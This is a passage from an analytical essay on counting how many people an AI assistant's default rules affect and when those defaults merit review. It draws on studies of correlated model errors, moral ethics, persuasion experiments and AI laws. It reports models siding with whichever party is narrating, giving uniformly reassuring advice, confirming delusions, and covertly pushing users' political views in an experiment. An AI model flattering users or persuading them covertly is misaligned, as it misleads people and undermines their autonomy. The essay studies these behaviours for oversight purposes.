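A family can escape one assistant's mistake by asking another company's assistant, if the two don't make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. They compared models in pairs and looked only at questions both had got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers anyway. On one set of questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On another set they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies.

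Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. If 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants and their rankings are unrelated, only about 0.3 percent of applicants get no interview. When each firm ranked résumés with a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none, though some may have been a poor fit for the job.

How much of this agreement is surprising depends on what one expected. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the same data, adjusting for some questions being harder than others. Two unrelated students will both do badly on the hard questions in an exam, and models may agree for the same reason. After this adjustment, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The result also depended on which models they compared. OpenAI's models hardly seemed correlated when they studied them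 alone, and the resemblance appeared only when they added models from other companies.

The cause of the agreement makes little difference to the heir with a disability. If every assistant overlooks the benefits, a second opinion doesn't help, whether the problem is hard or the assistants all learned the same error. The cause matters mainly for working out what to fix.

Creel and Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary treatment is not usually a moral wrong by itself. A manager who rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason does little lasting harm if other managers reject people for different reasons. But if many employers use one algorithm, or several trained on the same data, an arbitrary penalty for some feature can shut the same person out of job after job. On this view, the wrong is excluding someone from a wide range of opportunities without a good reason.

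Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without jobs. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person, and all rankings of the candidates are equally likely. If both firms use the same ranking, a given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm uses its own, the candidate ends up jobless in 12 of the 36 possible pairs. The chance is one in three either way, since there are three candidates and two jobs. A candidate rejected by one firm isn't necessarily rejected by both, because the second firm can hire the first firm's runner-up.

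This is a good reply about jobs, but it assumes the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan grant that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set mark, more people would find work when firms used different algorithms. They object only that this would require extra jobs. But one family can learn how to protect a disabled heir's benefits without taking that knowledge from another, so a variety of advisers could leave fewer heirs without good advice. Creel and Hellman's argument therefore seems stronger for advice than for hiring, provided families ask more than one adviser.

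Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that bias may be easier to detect and remove when all the outcomes come from one algorithm. That is a reason to review the shared rule, whether or not sharing it is unfair.

### The same family in different words

A model doesn't necessarily apply the same rule every time. If small changes in wording can switch an assistant from dividing equally to dividing by need, then its 2 million answers have less in common than we assume in the rule-level count.

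van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each one in several ways and asked four models who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, because the models disagreed with themselves in roughly 4 to 13 percent of cases when asked the same thing again. Retelling the conflict from another point of view, without the forum's usual phrases, altered 24.3 percent. Most of the instability was in cases where the blame was unclear to begin with.

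Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found more stability in five newer models, which gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least 9 of 10 pairs of reworded scenarios. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Changing only the nationality, age or similar traits of the people described altered one model's verdict in 3 of 10 scenarios, but in only 1 when the model reasoned before answering. All five models agreed on 79 of 100 scenarios, and their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance. A second model's opinion may therefore be more useful on a contested moral question than the research on exam questions suggests.

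The style of advice is more uniform than the verdicts. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared AI and human replies to 1,280 situations posted on Reddit. Between 91 and 99.8 percent of the replies from three leading models were mainly reassuring, versus 46 percent of the replies from people, who more often challenged the writer or offered practical help.

As with Claude's answers about whittling a knife, one rule can also produce different answers for different people. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that six models mentioned prescription drugs for quitting smoking much less often when the user appeared to be a teenager. Part of that difference is medically appropriate, and a single rule that takes age into account would produce it. In a less welcome example, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model sided with the narrator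 of a conflict about 45 percent of the time, no matter which party that was. Such a model might recommend a larger share of the inheritance for a daughter who nursed her father when she asks, and equal shares when her brother asks. These recommendations conflict, but both follow from the rule "support whoever is asking".

### How wide is the rule?

Even if an assistant is perfectly consistent, its rule can be described narrowly or broadly, and the number of people affected depends on the description. Suppose the billion conversations a year include 2 million about inheritances, 20 million about money within families, and 300 million that ask for advice of any kind. Suppose also that each conversation affects four people and, generously, that nobody is affected by more than one. The count is then 8 million if the rule is about inheritances, 80 million if it is about family money, and 1.2 billion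 if it is about advice.

None of these descriptions is obviously wrong. The assistant may favor equal shares for the same reason it tells parents to lend equally to their children, and both habits may come from a general preference for avoiding family quarrels. An answer can be typical under one description and unusual under another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI in programming contests, found that AI could standardize programmers' conventions while their problem-solving strategies remained varied, so whether AI had made their work alike depends on which of the two is compared.

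The question "what if everyone did that?" raises the same difficulty, because the answer depends on how one describes "that". American paperwork law avoids some of this difficulty by counting people who receive "identical questions", but two families rarely describe themselves to an assistant in identical words.

A developer could take advantage of this. Suppose it defines a separate rule for each combination of 50 states, 16 estate sizes and 10 family types, which makes 8,000 rules. If the 2 million conversations divide evenly among them, each rule covers 250 conversations and 1,000 people. The test requires review only above 1,000 people, so none of the rules is reviewed, and the assistant recommends equal shares under all 8,000.

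Jo and colleagues prove that however closely a group of models agree, an analyst can always find background factors detailed enough to make their answers look independent. Similarly, an analyst can describe the assistant's rules in so much detail that every answer seems to follow its own rule. Adding detail in either case doesn't show that the behavior differs.

The EPA did something similar, perhaps unintentionally, when it introduced its contamination model in a notice about six particular petitions. The notice's summary didn't mention the model, so readers with no interest in those petitions could easily miss it. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency may not introduce a proposed rule "in this crabwise fashion".

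### Testing matched cases

One answer to the problem of splitting is to count rules as separate only if they produce different behavior. This test is an inference from the method in *McLouth* and the experiments on rewording. Nobody in this literature has proposed it for deciding when to escalate.

Suppose the developer claims that estates in Ohio and estates in Texas fall under different rules. Testers write 200 descriptions of families in which the choice between equality and need doesn't depend on which state's law applies. They submit each description once with Ohio as the state and once with Texas, then repeat the Ohio version to measure how often the assistant's recommendation changes when the description doesn't. If the recommendations differ in 8 percent of the repeats and 9 percent of the Ohio–Texas pairs, the state has no visible effect, and the developer should count the two sets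 of conversations together. If they differ in 40 percent of the pairs, the assistant does treat the two states differently. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the 9 percent result and 7 for the 40 percent result, small enough to tell them apart easily.

The test cases should be ones on which sensible people disagree. If all four heirs are equally well off, nearly any adviser would recommend equal shares, so agreement would not be evidence of a common rule. Some cases should also have a different relative telling the story, to catch an assistant that supports whoever is asking. The requests should sound like real ones, too. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that six models pressed their own opinions more when users asked for advice about their own decision than when the decision belonged to somebody else in a hypothetical. A textbook puzzle about "a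 family" may therefore not show how an assistant would advise a real one.

The same procedure can show whether a rule is wider than the developer thinks. If the assistant recommends equal treatment for inheritances, loans and wedding gifts, even when the relatives' needs differ in the same way, "family money" is probably a better description of the rule's scope. The test can't distinguish between descriptions that fit the answers equally well. Someone also has to choose which comparisons to run, preferably a reviewer outside the company rather than staff who benefit from a low count.

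The test can fail when operators, the businesses that build their own products on a developer's model, add standing instructions that users don't see. A bank might tell the model to recommend equal shares, while a charity for disabled people might tell it to consider need first. The effects of such instructions are hard to predict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same task instructions from the user's message to the standing instructions, without changing the dilemmas, 11 percent of one model's verdicts changed and 39 percent of another's. By contrast, *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a skeptical and an earnest character built on one model, which sounded quite different but gave much the same advice about a friend's weak novel. Even if a developer has tested its own default, only a separate test of the bank's product can show which rule the bank's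 customers get.

Personalization limits matched cases just as it limits the audits that Cha criticizes. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) points out that people can unintentionally shift a model's answers through their saved settings or the model's memory of earlier sessions. Testers could invent histories or ask volunteers to run the cases from their own accounts, but they could cover only a small fraction of existing histories. Reports from users during real conversations would fill part of the gap.

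A model update can make the results obsolete immediately. The ICE tool had the same name and users on June 4 and June 6, 2017, but comparing cases from before the change would not have shown what it recommended afterwards. The developer of an assistant would have to repeat the matched cases with every new version, before release if possible, and keep the old answers for comparison.

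## Whether small or rare effects add up

Even when an assistant clearly applies one rule to everybody, a large rule-level count can be misleading, because it can result from either a tiny effect on almost everyone the rule reaches or a grave effect on very few of them.

Suppose 100 million people who use the same assistant vote in a national referendum. The assistant describes one side a little more warmly, which raises each user's chance of voting for it by 0.1 percentage points. That side gains about 100,000 votes, and if they all come from the other side, the margin moves by 200,000. The rule reached all 100 million users and changed how about 100,000 of them voted, though nobody can tell which ones. If it changed the result, it also affected everyone who lives under the new law.

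### People in crisis

Rare but grave cases can still involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

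These 1.2 million people a week are in need and are exposed to ChatGPT's way of handling such conversations. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harms them, and many may get a helpful answer. OpenAI estimated that recent changes had cut unsatisfactory answers in these conversations by 65 percent, but it didn't publish the rate that remained. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. The remaining 9 percent can't be applied to all 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, 12,000 people a week would get a poor answer, and many of those failures could share a cause because the answers come from one model.

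The 1.2 million figure is uncertain, because software that looks for something rare raises many false alarms. Suppose 0.1 percent of users are at risk, and the software finds 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 0.06 percent of everyone else. It would flag 0.15 percent of users, the same share OpenAI reported. But 480,000 of the 1.2 million people flagged would not be at risk, and the software would miss 80,000 who were.

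### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, asked how often a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, using a tool that summarizes patterns without showing researchers the conversations. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

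About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, as when Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. The other two dangers were rarer. Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was more common, appearing in about 1 in 300 conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person in crisis may have several conversations in a day.

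The researchers measured the potential for harm instead of actual harm because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values or does afterwards. They compared the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about an illness. Doctors could use this control to mislead patients, but most don't.

The researchers also looked for signs that the damage had already happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They consider these rates lower bounds, because people who follow bad advice may never come back to report it. But the ratings could also overstate the rates. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that standard treats "moderate" and "severe"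 as agreement, so the count of severe cases could be quite inaccurate.

The rates also vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of use. A developer reviewing its default for inheritance questions would learn more from the rate for family matters than from the overall rate.

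### How large is a push?

Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of whether 0.1 percentage points is realistic. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, these conversations moved opinions 9.4 points further than in a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

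The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The titles of two later papers state their main results: *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

But Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject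 came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved them by 0.034. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points and 1 point. Four in ten people in the quiet group never encountered the subject. People in that group whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for raising it heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

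This is good evidence against a large hidden effect, but it can't rule out one of 0.1 points. The margin of error around the 1-point estimate ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of participants, so an experiment of this design would need nearly 2 million participants to distinguish an effect of 0.1 points from zero. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects as small as the one they found could matter in a close election, so an effect too small for any ordinary experiment to detect could still decide a referendum.

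The researchers point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can look for a change in its answers to the same prompts instead of measuring votes. It's much easier to see that an assistant describes one side more warmly than to find the 100,000 people who voted differently because of it. Developers may not be looking for such changes themselves, though. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) complain that companies tune assistants to satisfy each user and leave effects on the population to later audits.

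### When the same person comes back

Effects can also build up within one person. The rule-level count leaves this out because it counts each person once, whether they have one conversation or a thousand.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and reasonable. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep offering them, until the user finds it harder to consider others.

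They warn that accumulation is "more than a count of small failures". The order of events matters, because a request for private information is more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. Details shared for separate tasks may also reveal much more together, and a later answer can undo an earlier mistake. Multiplying the average harm of one conversation by the number of conversations could therefore underestimate or overestimate the total.

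Li and colleagues suggest investigating whether repeated use is harmful, but do not claim that it is. Repeated use can help people learn or feel less lonely, but an average over all users may hide a subgroup that it harms. A developer would have to follow some users over time to detect such harm.

### The Harmless Torturers

Whether many slight effects can amount to a serious wrong is also a moral question. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that people are too quick to ignore effects because they are small. In his best-known example, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times on a machine connected to the victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together the turns cause severe pain.

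The torturers then change their method. Each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. If imperceptible effects could never make an act wrong, none of these Harmless Torturers would be acting wrongly, which Parfit thinks is plainly false.

Parfit gives two possible explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Perhaps each torturer adds a little pain to a thousand people, which makes a large total. Or perhaps each act is wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause great suffering. Parfit thinks it safer to appeal to the whole set, since some people deny that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing.

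That explanation applies easily to an AI developer. Each torturer can say that he doesn't control the other 999, but the developer controls the assistant's side of all 100 million conversations. The referendum also resembles the torture in that the slight pushes combine into one result.

The resemblance is weaker when effects stay scattered. If an assistant wastes five minutes for each of a million people, nobody loses more than five minutes. Parfit writes that tiny benefits to very many people can add up to a large total. But in the examples that make this convincing, such as altruists who each add a pint of water to a cart for a thousand thirsty men, each person receives many tiny effects. His argument shows that scattered losses count for something, but it doesn't show how many would outweigh a death.

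Parfit makes a similar argument about small chances, which applies more directly to people in crisis. An engineer might dismiss a one-in-a-million chance that a reactor part will cause a catastrophe on a given day. But if there are many reactors, each with many such parts, the risk will soon have been taken a million times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe will be about 63 percent. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its constitution, under which Claude should refuse some tasks that only one user in a million could misuse. By the same reasoning, a fault in one out of 100,000 answers to people in crisis is worth finding, since it would affect about 12 people a week.

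### One complaint at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition. Under his theory of contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other*, an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject on their own behalf. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Each of the others would suffer only a headache, so Ann has the strongest individual claim and we should save her, even if the others number in the billions.

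Many people find comparing claims one by one right about headaches but too strict elsewhere. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments. The first is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before we save one from death. The second is that we should save one person from death before we spare any number of people a very minor harm. Comparing claims one by one doesn't explain the first judgment, and adding up all the claims doesn't explain the second.

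Voorhoeve's solution is a form of limited aggregation, which Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* explains. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We should then choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

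Under this approach, the result can depend, awkwardly, on whether two cases are treated as one decision or two. Suppose that a claim counts if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim against it. In one case, two claims of strength 60 outweigh one of 100, by 120 to 100. In another, ten claims of 25 outweigh one of 40, by 250 to 40. Now suppose a developer has to decide both cases together, with both winning groups on one side and both losing groups on the other. The ten claims of 25 no longer count, because the strongest claim against them is now 100. The totals become 120 and 140, so the side that lost both separate cases wins the combined one.

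The numbers are invented, but the problem is known. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, attributes it to Joe Horton and argues that limited aggregation can survive it. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the approach against related objections from Tomlin. But even if Hart and Mann are right, a supporter of limited aggregation can't judge each conversation separately and assume the verdicts hold for the whole rule.

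### Before or after anyone is hit

People who compare complaints one by one also disagree about when to compare them. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Rüger illustrates this with Frick's example of a million children whom a virus will kill unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.

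About 1,000 children will die if we choose the riskier vaccine. If we judge by outcomes, we should choose the safe one, because the complaint of any child who dies is stronger than a complaint about a paralyzed leg. If we judge by prospects, we should choose the riskier one, because it is the better bet for each child, and we could truthfully tell every parent that we had done what was best for their child. For example, if life in full health scores 10 and life with a paralyzed leg scores 8, each child's expected score is 8 with the safe vaccine and 9.99 with the riskier one.

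Rüger rejects this argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or slightly disfigure the other 25. If we can see who is in the weakest box, Frick's view requires us to save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of dying, and Frick's view permits us to let the villain kill the one in the weakest box. Rüger can't see why painting over the glass should make a moral difference.

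Before release, a developer may know only that some small share of users will be in danger of suicide. During a conversation, the assistant can often tell which users are in danger. Someone who describes a plan has shown that they are one of them, so the developer can no longer justify the default just by saying it was a good bet for the average user. Frick's view then supports judging the assistant's answer from the position of people in crisis, whose prospects are much worse than everyone else's.

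Almost any useful activity, such as driving, will gravely harm somebody if enough people do it. Barbara Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) objects that if we judge only by outcomes, a ban on trading one person's grave harm for many small benefits would rule out all such activity. Judging by people's prospects instead avoids this problem, but *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) questions whether that approach differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

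### A referendum and a safety check

The two illustrations need more detail before these views can lead to different answers. Suppose the side the assistant favors in the referendum wants to end a disability benefit. Ending it would save each of the 100 million voters $5 a year and cost 5,000 disabled people $10,000 each.

In the crisis case, suppose a developer considers having the assistant, by default, spend five minutes checking on anyone who mentions death. Over a year, the check would delay 50 million people who are in no danger, such as novelists and mourners, and would save one person, who would live 50 years longer as a result. The delays add up to about 475 years.

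| View | Should the benefit end? | Should the assistant make the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Add every effect | Yes, if we add money: $500 million saved, $50 million lost | No, if we add time: 475 years lost, 50 gained |
| Compare outcomes one by one | No: losing $10,000 is worse than losing $5 | Yes: losing 50 years is worse than losing five minutes |
| Compare prospects one by one | No: the people at risk are already known | No, unless the assistant can tell who is at risk |
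| Limited aggregation | No: savings of $5 are too slight to count | Yes: delays of five minutes are too slight to count |

Someone who adds up well-being instead of money might want to keep the benefit, because $10,000 matters so much to the people who would lose it. People might also object to an assistant that secretly takes sides, whatever the result.

For the safety check, judging by each user's prospects gives the same answer as adding up the effects on everyone. If nobody knows who is in danger, each user gives up five minutes for a 1 in 50 million chance of gaining 50 years, an expected gain of about half a minute. But if the assistant can recognize the people at risk, it can make the check only with them, and the conflict largely disappears. It is less clear how limited aggregation should handle small risks of serious harm, because a one-in-a-million chance of death might count as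 a grave claim or a trivial one. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) examines how to extend limited aggregation to these risks.

### Reviewing a rule that may be justified

A developer can escalate a default without settling this dispute. Escalation only requires a reason for somebody else to look at the default, and there is one under all four views. People who add up effects need totals. Reviewers looking for the strongest complaint have to find the person the rule hurts most, who may appear in one conversation out of a million. To judge prospects, they need probabilities estimated from many conversations. Someone reading a single transcript can't get any of these facts.

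A right to review can also exist when the decision is correct. The Supreme Court voided the Denver paving charges because the owners had been denied a proper hearing, without first finding that the charges were too high. Philosophers make a comparable distinction about compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers what society owes to the victims of risky activities that benefit people overall. By analogy, people disadvantaged by a default could deserve to have their objections considered, even if the default is the best one available.

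Review takes time, and almost everything an assistant does has some slight effect on a great many people, so someone has to make a rough estimate of the effects before calling for a review. The estimate should include the total effect on everyone and, separately, the worst effect that any one person could plausibly suffer. Greeting users with "Hello" instead of "Hi" reaches all of them but is trivial on both measures, so it doesn't need a review. The push in the referendum has a large total effect, and a fault in the crisis answers could be fatal to an individual.

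A number-affected test uses neither measure directly. With a threshold of 1,000, it would catch the referendum, where 100,000 people vote differently, but it would miss a fault in the crisis answers that gravely harmed 12 people a week, because that is only about 600 a year. The developer could catch that fault by counting everyone the default reaches, since 1.2 million people in crisis is far above the threshold, but it would then have to send the greeting to a panel as well.

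## Where to set the threshold when every default reaches millions

A developer that sends its assistant's greeting to a panel for review will have to send almost every other default too. The assistant in the inheritance example holds a billion conversations a year. If each concerns four people, a situation has to come up only 251 times, or about once in 4 million conversations, for its rule-level count to pass 1,000. The counts for how the assistant rounds numbers and for its habit of putting lists in alphabetical order easily pass 1,000. Because nearly every default meets this test, the developer can't use it to decide which ones to review.

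This objection is hard to answer because a critic can accept the case for counting across the rule and still raise it. If the developer's staff find 10,000 defaults and each review panel costs $500,000, reviewing them all would cost $5 billion.

Raising the threshold makes the problem worse because it excludes rare situations first, however serious they are. At 1 million people, the test would exclude the assistant's advice to 40,000 people with a rare illness, who could die if it is wrong, but would still include the alphabetical lists.

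### Counting the affected

Suppose the assistant writes July 4 as 7/4. Over a year, 100 million people each see one date in this form, and 1 in 1,000 takes it for April 7. Most of them notice the mistake within a minute or two and lose perhaps 50 cents' worth of time. If the assistant wrote out the month, nobody would be confused.

Counting the people affected instead of the people reached cuts the figure for dates from 100 million to 100,000, and the figure for inheritances from 8 million to 2 million. The inheritance default now looks like the larger of the two, which is an improvement, but both figures are still far above 1,000. This count also takes more work, because the developer has to predict what people would have done under another rule, whereas it can estimate reach from its records.

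One attraction of using reach instead is that it is easy to measure. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and they look for measures that companies can easily check. They worry mainly about slight biases that add up across millions of users, like the push in the referendum. They expect such harms to be less severe than those from the most capable models, but describe them as "almost certainly materialising right now".

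This definition suits a model's influence on its own users. But in the inheritance example, it would include only one heir per family and leave out the 6 million who never spoke to the assistant.

### Counting only changes

The developer could also review a default only when it changes. The date format would then need no review, while an update that moved the assistant from equal shares to division by need would get one. But this rule would exempt the oldest defaults, including those that nobody chose. If the assistant has favored equal shares since its release, nobody would ever examine that default.

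Gradual change could also escape review. Suppose the threshold for a change is 100,000 people, and each monthly update switches the advice from equal shares to division by need for another 4 percent of the 500,000 families in which the choice matters. Each update affects 80,000 heirs, so none is reviewed. After a year, 48 percent of these families, with 960,000 heirs, get the opposite advice. Spreading a change over time avoids review much as splitting one rule into thousands might. The developer can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that a panel reviewed. The second update would then bring the total to 160,000, which is above the threshold.

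A default can also become harmful without changing, for example if a government lowers the savings limit for a disability benefit. Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers both possibilities by requiring the largest online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A developer could likewise review changes as they arise and recheck old defaults on a schedule.

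### Weighing severity

The developer can easily tell the two examples apart by multiplying what is at stake for each person by the number of people affected. The choice of inheritance rule moves $60 billion a year, and the date format wastes about $50,000 worth of time. The effects of the inheritance rule are also harder to reverse, because a confused reader can ask again, but a family that has signed a settlement and spent the money can't easily start over.

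But somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice settles part of the moral question before any panel meets. The $60 billion changes hands within families, so a developer who counted only net losses would get zero. One who cared more about poor heirs than rich ones would get a third answer, and a supporter of limited aggregation might ignore the wasted minutes.

A weighted total can also hide rare disasters, so the developer needs a separate estimate of the worst effect on any one person. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 people who misread a date miss a court deadline or take a medicine on the wrong day. That would justify a change but hardly a panel, because the assistant can write out the month.

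### Lighter and heavier review

Whichever of these measures the developer uses, it doesn't have to send defaults straight to a panel. It could run an inexpensive automatic test on all 10,000 defaults, have staff look at the doubtful ones, and send only a few to the panel.

| Stage | Defaults examined | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | 10,000 | $50 | $500,000 |
| Staff review | 300 | $10,000 | $3 million |
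| Panel | 10 | $500,000 | $5 million |

The total is $8.5 million instead of $5 billion. The date format would probably stop with the staff, who could fix it in an afternoon, while the inheritance default would go to the panel. Most defaults would never escalate beyond the automatic test, which doesn't involve a person.

The automatic test is the weak point because it may clear a default it should have stopped. Staff could check this by examining 100 of the 9,700 cleared defaults, chosen at random, for another $1 million. If 1 percent of the cleared defaults were seriously flawed, the sample would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them.

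Tiered review seems to be the best fix, partly because it can use all the others. Reviewers can use the number of people affected to help decide which defaults deserve a closer look, and severity, reversibility and recent changes to help decide how closely to examine them.

### What existing laws count

Legislators have faced the same choice of what to count, and their thresholds differ in more than size.

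| Law | Threshold | What it counts | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Paperwork Reduction Act | 10 | People or organizations that receive identical questions within 12 months | Rule |
| US Congressional Review Act | $100 million a year | Effect on the economy | Rule |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million | Average monthly users in the EU | Whole service |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 | Registered business users in the EU | Whole model |
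| California SB 53 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Deaths and serious injuries, or property damage, from one incident | Incident |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | The same as in California | Incident |

The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires federal agencies to get approval before they collect information from the public. It has the lowest threshold and the clearest rule-level count. The U.S. Code definition covers "identical questions" that an agency puts to "ten or more persons". According to the Department of Energy's *Ten or More Persons*, the count runs over any 12-month period and includes independent bodies to which the first recipient will probably pass the questions. If an agency sends a form to 5 states and each passes it to 3 towns, the count is 20. A developer using this method would count heirs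 who never used the assistant.

Almost any government form will go to ten people, so a threshold of ten excludes very little. Coverage depends mostly on the words "identical questions". An agency generally knows when it is issuing a form, but a developer may not know what all its defaults are.

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress block federal rules and delays most major ones while Congress decides. An effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year is enough to make a rule major. The inheritance default moves 600 times that amount, while the date format moves one 2,000th of it. A dollar threshold separates these two defaults clearly, but it works poorly for harms without a price, such as a bad answer to somebody in crisis.

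The European thresholds identify companies or models that need attention. The Digital Services Act's figure of 45 million is meant to match about 10 percent of the EU's population (legalblog.ie, *Large Platforms & Engines*). The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, after OpenAI declared at least that many monthly users (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, and adds that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's different functions.

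The head count therefore selects a service but not any particular default within it. The choice of what to examine comes later, in the risk assessment, which must take severity and probability into account.

The EU AI Act also uses the number of users to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Annex XIII lists seven criteria, including the number of registered end-users, for which it gives no figure. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users have access to it. Article 7 comes closer to a test for defaults, but it sets no threshold. It requires the Commission, when deciding whether to add a use of AI to the high-risk list, to consider whether the harm could affect many people and how easily it could be reversed.

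### Sixty deaths in sixty conversations

California and New York count harm instead of users. AGORA's copy of the enacted *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

The December 2025 version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 or more deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now sets the same threshold as California's law, more than 50 people in a single incident.

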